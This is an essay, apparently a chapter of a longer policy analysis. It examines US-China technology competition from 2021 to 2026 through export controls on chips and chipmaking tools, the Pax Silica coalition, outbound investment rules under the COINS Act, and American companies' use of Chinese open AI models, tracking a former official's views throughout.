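The US–EU Trade and Technology Council first met in Pittsburgh in September 2021. It resembled the work Feldstein had recommended to repair transatlantic relations, and because the EU took part as a whole, Washington did not have to choose among its members. Ten working groups covered subjects from export controls to technical standards. The council was most useful in responding to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Its officials already knew one another, which helped the two sides impose similar export controls quickly. The two sides also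 set up an early-warning system for chip shortages. But the council could not bind either side, and it never produced a common export-control policy toward China. Ministers met for the sixth time in April 2024, and the Trump administration held no ministerial meeting in 2025.

The controls on chipmaking tools are stronger evidence that small groups can work. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and tools to China in October 2022, then pressed Japan and the Netherlands to follow. Japan's rules, covering 23 types of equipment, took effect in July 2023. Dutch licensing rules for some advanced lithography machines followed that September, and the Dutch government extended its controls in 2024 and 2025. *Common Code* had singled out these three countries, and they introduced their controls without a new organisation, a secretariat or a vote.

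The episode went fairly well as a test of coordination, whether or not the controls slowed China. But for nine to eleven months, Chinese factories could still order many tools from Japan and the Netherlands that American companies could no longer sell them. Persuasion was probably not the only reason Japan and the Netherlands agreed. Washington claims legal control over the American technology in Dutch and Japanese machines, so both governments knew it could try to block some sales itself. A working group of officials and academics would not have that leverage on its own.

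The broadest coalition so far is Pax Silica, which the Trump administration set up to secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips and AI equipment. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and Britain signed its declaration on 12 December 2025, according to Hudson Institute (2026). All but Singapore were on Manuel's 2019 list. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists Taiwan, the EU and Canada as guests, and also counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as founders, perhaps because they took part in the opening summit. Neither of the two places Manuel had added to her chip group was among the first signatories.

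Pax Silica grew quickly. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed next, and the European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, counted 25 signatories by August. Because Pax Silica includes two Gulf monarchies, it is not an alliance of democracies. What members can supply, including money and energy, matters more than the shared values that were central to the Tech 10.

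The coalition's results are harder to judge than its size. The National (2026) reported that in June Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said a project called Pax Pass would soon start for members shipping valuable AI goods through Panama. The same month, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate AI statement that favours growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). These signatures and plans are a reasonable start for a coalition less than a year old, but they do not yet show that any supply chain has become safer.

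### Choosing sides

Meanwhile, China's President Xi Jinping launched a rival, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2026. According to Cronin, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, China plans to use its AI diplomacy to offer open-source models, training, technical standards and help with infrastructure, which Feldstein's swing states could use.

Reuters reported in August that the State Department had responded by drafting an ultimatum, a letter telling the 35 countries that had signed the AI statement that they could not belong to both camps. The draft reads, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*). Only Kazakhstan belonged to both at the time.

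One argument for the letter is that members of a supply-chain coalition may share sensitive information and investment opportunities. An American official told Reuters that a country could hardly be a trusted partner while also joining China's project. But Kazakhstan's minerals make it valuable to Pax Silica, which would lose them if Kazakhstan left. The letter also conflicts with the main advantage of Manuel's 2021 design, which let a country work with Washington on one subject and stay out of another. An all-or-nothing rule would suit close allies, who were unlikely to join China's organisation anyway, and would be hardest on the undecided countries that the United States most needs to win over.

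Even close allies have become less sure of Washington. CEPA's Polyakova wrote that American moves on trade, defence and technology had made Europeans fear losing access to cloud computing and payment services. Some want to reduce their dependence on the United States. She thought this would fail, citing estimates that replacing American technology would cost more than €5 trillion. That is a good argument against replacing all of it, but it has little bearing on whether a government should have a European backup for its tax records or hospital data.

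Doshi is more hopeful. By his figures, the United States and its main allies together have three times China's economic output and one and a half times its share of world manufacturing, though he concedes that this advantage is "entirely theoretical" until they cooperate. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions summarised his three replies to those who think Trump has damaged the alliances too badly: the alternatives are worse for everyone, alliances survived earlier shocks such as France's withdrawal from NATO's military command, and allies increasingly depend on American markets and weapons. The third reply is the most concrete, but depending on an unpredictable partner gives a country reason to look for a way out as well as to stay close.

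Doshi also wants Congress to write commitments to allies into law, because a new president can easily reverse executive orders. The record since 2021 supports him. The Trade and Technology Council faded when administrations lost interest in it, but the Dutch and Japanese controls are part of those countries' own laws and did not need regular summits to stay in force.

Manuel made her clearest recent statement on allies at a panel in December 2025, recorded in Aspen Security Forum's *The China Challenge* (2025). When the moderator asked whether American policy toward India and Europe was consistent with treating China as the main challenge, she said there were "raging inconsistencies". She agreed that Europe should pay more for its defence and called India one of the most protectionist countries on earth, but she thought the United States should settle such disputes with friends in private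 and then show "a united front". She worried that this was not happening. She also wanted Washington to work with allies to deny China the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, though she thought the Biden administration's controls had gone "a little far".

Private diplomacy is good advice for a disagreement over export licences but less useful for tariffs, which foreign companies and voters notice at once. Manuel did not say which American policies should change to make a united front possible, or what she now thought of her 2021 working groups.

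There is little public record of her views since then. She joined a July 2026 panel whose subjects included the future of American alliances, but CISAC's *Aspen Security Forum 2026* (2026) does not quote her. According to Russia Matters' *Nicholas Burns at Aspen Security Forum* (2026), Burns, her former boss, argued at the same conference for competing with China and Russia over technology through NATO and the Asian allies. He said the United States would have less leverage if it dealt with either country alone.

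In an interview described in CISAC's *Entering Era with 'Extreme Cyberwarfare Enabled by AI'*, Manuel warned that the race was no longer only about chips, because open-source models such as China's DeepSeek were "nearly as good" as Mythos, a leading model from the American company Anthropic. This is a problem for any alliance built around chips, because six governments can agree to withhold a lithography machine from China but have no similar way to stop Indonesia or Kenya from downloading a free Chinese model. They would have to offer something those countries liked better.

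## Investment limits, export controls and decoupling from 2021 to 2026

In her 2021 interview with The Wire China, Manuel partly answered her 2018 question about American money in Chinese technology companies. She said any limits had to be "narrowly tailored", and that they had to be multilateral because otherwise European investors would replace the Americans or the money would go through another country.

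She then considered three possible bans. Washington could bar investment in companies directly affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, China's military, in companies that took part in abuses against Uighurs and Tibetans, or in every area it considered strategically important. She thought the last would be too broad, but she did not endorse either of the narrower bans and called all of these "really difficult calls".

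Manuel did not say how close a company's ties to the army had to be for a ban to apply, or whether a ban should cover publicly traded shares as well as stakes in start-ups. She also did not say what Washington should do if its allies refused to join. If all limits have to be multilateral, one reluctant government with a large investment industry can block any of them.

She also said that the United States had never restricted where American companies could invest, but Congress banned new American investment in South Africa in 1986, and President Clinton did the same for Burma in 1997. Those sanctions applied to whole countries. Restricting investment in particular technologies in one of America's largest trading partners was new, and she was right that Washington had no good mechanism for it.

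### From a narrow investment rule to a broad one

In June 2021 President Biden rewrote a Trump order that banned Americans from buying securities of companies linked to the Chinese military. The new version named 59 companies, including Huawei and Hikvision, and extended the ban to surveillance technology and some firms involved in the repression of Uighurs. It applied only to publicly traded securities, so Americans could still legally buy private stakes in start-ups.

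In August 2023, an order directed the Treasury to also regulate private investment in chips, quantum technology and AI. Emily Benson, a trade analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Outbound Investment Controls*, said the order was the first of its kind and was meant to close a gap between export controls and the screening of inbound investment.

The resulting Treasury rule, in force since January 2025, is fairly narrow. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that trains an AI model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, or 10²⁴ if the training data is mainly biological. Below those limits they may invest, but must report the investment if the model used more than 10²³ operations. The rule also bans investment in companies developing AI of any size that they intend for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. The Californians who want to back Larch's rival in Shanghai may not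 invest if its chips are as powerful as those the United States restricts for export, but only have to file a report if the chips are weaker.

These thresholds exempt most Chinese AI companies from the ban, but they can also exempt important ones. DeepSeek's V3 model was the basis of the system that alarmed American investors in January 2025. By the company's own figures, it used 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for each of 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in training. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the level for a ban. An American could have invested in DeepSeek, one of China's best AI developers, and would only have had to notify the Treasury. A stricter rule would not have stopped DeepSeek, though, because its money came from a Chinese hedge fund.

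In December 2025 Congress put the programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the annual defence bill. The act covers chips, AI, quantum technology, supercomputing and hypersonic systems, and lets the Treasury add other fields. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed rules to carry out the act and added biotechnology, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026).

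The proposal is much wider than the current rule and would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The ban would cover a Shanghai start-up with a small model for reading X-rays as well as DeepSeek. It would also cover companies that make brain-computer interfaces, including devices that sit outside the skull. Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (2026) notes that the proposal has no technical threshold for these companies and no exemption for small direct investments. The public can comment until 7 December 2026, according to U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), so the narrower rule still applies.

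The Treasury justifies the proposal by citing China's military modernisation, surveillance and human rights abuses, concerns close to those behind the narrower bans Manuel discussed. But the proposal selects companies by sector, the approach she thought too broad. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) likewise calls the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that had mostly been relaxed about technology controls.

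American law has not met her multilateral test either. According to Awan's *Reining in outbound investment is long overdue*, G7 leaders acknowledged in Hiroshima in 2023 that managing outbound investment could complement other controls. But when the American rule took effect in January 2025, no other G7 country had a comparable ban. That month the European Commission asked EU members to review their companies' investments abroad in chips, AI and quantum technology, but the review only gathers information and does not prohibit any investments.

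### How much a ban can achieve

Emily Kilcrease of CNAS and Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a political scientist, hold views close to Manuel's. In testimony to Congress, Kilcrease (2024) argued for stopping particular transactions that could pass industrial know-how to China, rather than imposing broad controls on capital. Danzman (2022) also wanted narrow limits and action with allies, and pointed out that export controls can stop technology shipments but miss some of the help that active investors provide. In the Atlantic Council's *Sand in the Silicon* (2022), they added that investors should be able to understand the rule and that the government should have enough staff to run it, two practical conditions that Manuel had not mentioned.

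Their emphasis on know-how weakens Manuel's claim that money from elsewhere would replace American money. A European fund may not be able to provide the advice, contacts and recruits that an experienced Silicon Valley investor brings, even if it can invest as much. An American ban could therefore have some effect even if allies did not join it, especially on young companies.

A broad ban also has advantages. Civilian AI can be put to military use, and a rule without thresholds is easier to follow and does not go out of date when training becomes cheaper. But a ban would cut off investment that had already shrunk. At an Aspen Security Forum panel in July 2024, Manuel said that net foreign direct investment in China had fallen from more than $300 billion at its peak to $33 billion in 2023, largely because of China's weak economy. Investors also learn about the companies they own, so a ban would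 reduce what the United States knows about Chinese laboratories, which matters more in fields where China leads than it did when China was behind.

### Trade in soybeans, separation in chips

At the same panel, the moderator asked Manuel whether the United States was de-risking or moving toward a broader decoupling. She answered by sector. China needed American food, and she wanted those sales to continue. Starbucks, McDonald's and Nike raised no security concern, and films were a source of American soft power. Banks and private equity firms had pulled back. She expected the separation to become "more and more complete" only in technology.

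Her recommendation was milder than her forecast. When Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, asked whether anyone could agree on what was strategic, she replied that it was "not even all of technology", and that the more narrowly Washington defined it, the better. This suggests she favours de-risking for the economy as a whole and something close to decoupling for a few technologies, such as the most advanced chips and the machines that make them.

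Her fellow panellist Stephen Biegun, a former deputy secretary of state, doubted that companies could stay in this middle position. He said they can plan for higher wages or prices but not for an undefined risk, so they tend to go straight from de-risking to decoupling. He thought clear rules would help. Chinese contacts had told him, he said, that they accepted security controls in principle but feared the list would keep growing, and the October 2026 proposal suggests that this fear was reasonable.

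Manuel also thought people gave Washington too much credit or blame for the separation. In directive number 79, nicknamed "Delete America", China told state-owned enterprises and other organisations to remove American technology, especially hardware. If Beijing wants to replace American products anyway, softer American rules will not fully restore the old relationship.

Manuel said that one can win a race by hobbling the other runner or by running faster, and that American export-control officials were working on the first. Lo, one of her critics in Asia, took this in *The failure of US industrial policy and ‘China containment’ looms* as an admission that Washington was trying to hold China back. He was right about the policy, since chip controls exist to slow a competitor. But Manuel was arguing for running faster, and she next complained that Congress had authorised about $175 billion for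 science and paid out little of it.

### Can export controls win the race?

In 2021 Manuel told The Wire China that the idea that America could "export control" its way out of the competition was "fanciful". She said that many technologies could be contained during the Cold War, when some of the most advanced chips went only into missiles, but that such chips now powered AI and were made in Taiwan, South Korea and elsewhere.

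Her reason now looks weaker than her conclusion, because America does not need to make the chips itself if it can restrict the tools that everyone needs to make them. Schmidt argued in 2024 that the genius of the Biden controls was to find such a control point in ASML, but he warned that ordinary chips and software offered none.

The evidence on chips mostly favours the controls. In December 2025 an expert at a CFR briefing said that Nvidia's H200, the best chip of the company's previous generation, was six times better than the best chip available to China. The expert added that China did not plan to match the H200 for two years. CNAS (2025) identified high-end computing for training AI as the most important thing China could not yet produce at scale.

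Schmidt told the 2024 panel that only Alibaba and ByteDance were doing significant work on large AI models in China and that the start-ups were struggling. Six months later, Manuel told The Washington Times (2025) that DeepSeek's latest model was "virtually as good" as the American ones, and in some areas better. The shortage of chips may have shaped this success. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that China, constrained largely by American controls, concentrated on spreading cheap models that anyone can download and that are close to the best.

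These findings are compatible because a country with fewer good chips can still train a strong model, but has less capacity to run models for millions of customers or try out many new ideas. The controls have probably slowed China, though nobody can observe how far it would have got without them. They have not prevented China from having capable AI, so Manuel was right that they could not settle the competition.

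The most common objection is that controls make China build its own industry sooner. An article in Just Security made a version of this argument. It accepted limits on some advanced chips but opposed banning the weaker ones Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. The Associated Press' *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) also reported that the restrictions had spurred China's efforts. But Beijing had wanted self-sufficiency in chips since at least Made in China 2025, and continued to pursue it when Washington relaxed the rules.

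### Chips as bargaining material

Washington's controls became much less predictable in 2025. President Trump's April tariffs started a trade war in which American rates reached 145 per cent and Chinese rates 125 per cent, according to the Reagan Foundation's *Winning the Competition, Not the Negotiation*. In an interview that year in U.S. News' *Former U.S. Diplomat*, Manuel said that "nobody wants a complete rupture". She expected hard bargaining and thought China might make concessions on intellectual property or on access for American financial firms.

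The truce of October 2025 was more modest, and each side mostly reversed its own recent measures against the other. China agreed to resume buying soybeans and to keep exporting critical minerals. The United States suspended its new port fees for Chinese ships and a rule that had extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies. The suspension also showed Beijing that pressure over minerals could get Washington to relax controls it had justified on security grounds.

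The Trump administration blocked Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, according to David Feith, a former Trump official. On 8 December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 there too. Two days later, on an Aspen Security Forum panel, Manuel called for denying China the most advanced chips and said it was "a mistake to let the H-200 go". Supporters of the sale hoped to keep China dependent on American technology. Manuel answered that the Chinese were racing to end that dependence and would use the good American chips in the meantime.

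Events partly supported Manuel. CNAS reported that Chinese authorities were weighing $70 billion in new incentives for domestic chipmakers after the decision. But by May 2026 Nvidia had completed no H200 sales, which the commerce secretary blamed on Chinese policy, according to an opinion piece in The Washington Times. By then, the decision had neither made China dependent nor given it the computing power she feared.

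Manuel's position in December 2025 was tougher than the word "fanciful" suggests, but consistent with it. She told the panel that a country can "only do so much to hobble your opponent" and must mostly focus on running faster. Controls can give it time to do that if they stay in place. She worried about the "back and forth", with good reason, because repeatedly imposing and lifting controls gives China a motive to replace American chips while still letting it stockpile them.

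On 12 June 2026, Washington put export controls on AI models themselves, restricting Anthropic's two most capable ones, but later lifted the controls, according to NCUSCR's *Open or Closed*. Around the same time, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot released strong models that anyone could download. Foreign customers who lost access to Anthropic's models could try a Chinese one, which may not have been as good but required no American licence.

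### When the technology is in China

Manuel's July 2026 essay, *China's New Technology Trap*, argues that the story Americans long told themselves, "We invent, they copy us", is badly out of date. She lists fields in which Schmidt and others see China as a leader: open-source AI models, drones, robotics, advanced manufacturing, electric vehicles, batteries and self-driving systems. She writes that American companies now have much to learn from China. The trap in her title is that these companies may need more of China's best technology just as Beijing is "tightening the legal net around it".

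Manuel cites a tracker by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute as evidence of China's lead. The tracker counts highly cited research papers, so it measures leadership in research better than product quality. In batteries, drones and electric cars, China's sales alone show its lead. ITIF's *A Policymaker’s Guide to China’s Technology Security Strategy* (2025) had reached a similar view the year before, concluding that China lagged in some sectors but led in many, and that its policy included preserving its existing advantages.

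On 1 June 2026, China's State Council published new rules on outbound investment that take effect in July. Chinese companies must get approval before exporting export-controlled goods, technology, services or related data, or using them abroad, according to Caixin Global's *China Arms Itself With New Legal Tools to Scrutinize Overseas Investment* (2026). The rules also give officials broad powers to examine overseas deals and respond to foreign sanctions. One probable cause was Meta's $2 billion bid for Manus, an AI company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. Beijing blocked the deal on national-security grounds. Fu Fangjian, a finance professor at SMU in Singapore, linked the case to the new rules but did not think they signalled a general turn against investing abroad.

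Others take a darker view of China's outbound investment rules. FDD's *China Introduces New Outbound Investment Laws To Prevent U.S. Decoupling* (2026) places them among Beijing's tools of economic coercion, along with limits on AI workers leaving the country. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *When Chinese Tech Leaves China, Beijing Follows* stresses that they are vague, since a hint of a threat is enough to start an investigation. Even if Fu is right that most projects will pass, a company that can't tell what is allowed will often ask permission or drop the deal, so vague rules can hold back more technology than officials formally block.

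Suppose Larch wants to move into robotics by buying a Shanghai company with excellent control software. The Treasury's proposal would forbid the purchase because the company develops AI, and Beijing could forbid it because the software would leave China. If Larch licensed the software instead, it might avoid the American ban but not the Chinese one. The Treasury has already recognised the value of such licences in medicine. *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* (Liu, 2026) reports that the proposal covers many kinds of drug developer but does not cover licensing deals.

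A policy designed to stop leaks is based on the assumption that Americans have the valuable knowledge. That is still true of the most advanced chips, and there is still a case for guarding them. In batteries or drones, broad limits on investment and joint research would mostly keep Americans from learning from China. Manuel made a narrower version of this argument in 2018, when she valued Chinese investors for their access to Shenzhen's factories. The argument is stronger now, although buying more Chinese technology also gives Beijing more to withhold.

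### Chinese models in American companies

Open AI models are the exception to the trap, at least for now, because their developers give them away. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published an investigation of American companies that use these models. The committees' Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compared the models to Huawei equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

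Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one built into a larger system would take six months. Neither company has paid the models' developers. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, which the committees accepted greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

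The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Beijing cannot recall a model that Airbnb has already downloaded, so a cut-off would deprive Airbnb only of later versions. But a model can contain hidden flaws, and companies can rename and adapt it until nobody knows where it came from. The chairs also noted that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such restrictions would make the models part of the trap Manuel described.

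Manuel and the chairs disagree more sharply about how China caught up. The chairs found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities taken from American models, with fake accounts used to collect the models' answers for training. That is close to the story of American invention and Chinese copying that Manuel calls out of date. Such copying may explain a good part of China's progress in AI, but not its lead in batteries, drones or electric cars.

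The chairs' most worrying example is a model from Zhipu, a company on the Entity List. In September an American developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The listing had not kept Zhipu from building such a model. The chairs also proposed barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, but this would not stop an attacker from downloading one.

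Their plan to build American open models is closer to Manuel's call to run faster. It would give companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash a reason to switch. If a wider ban came before those models were good and cheap enough, these companies would have to pay more for the same work or do without it.
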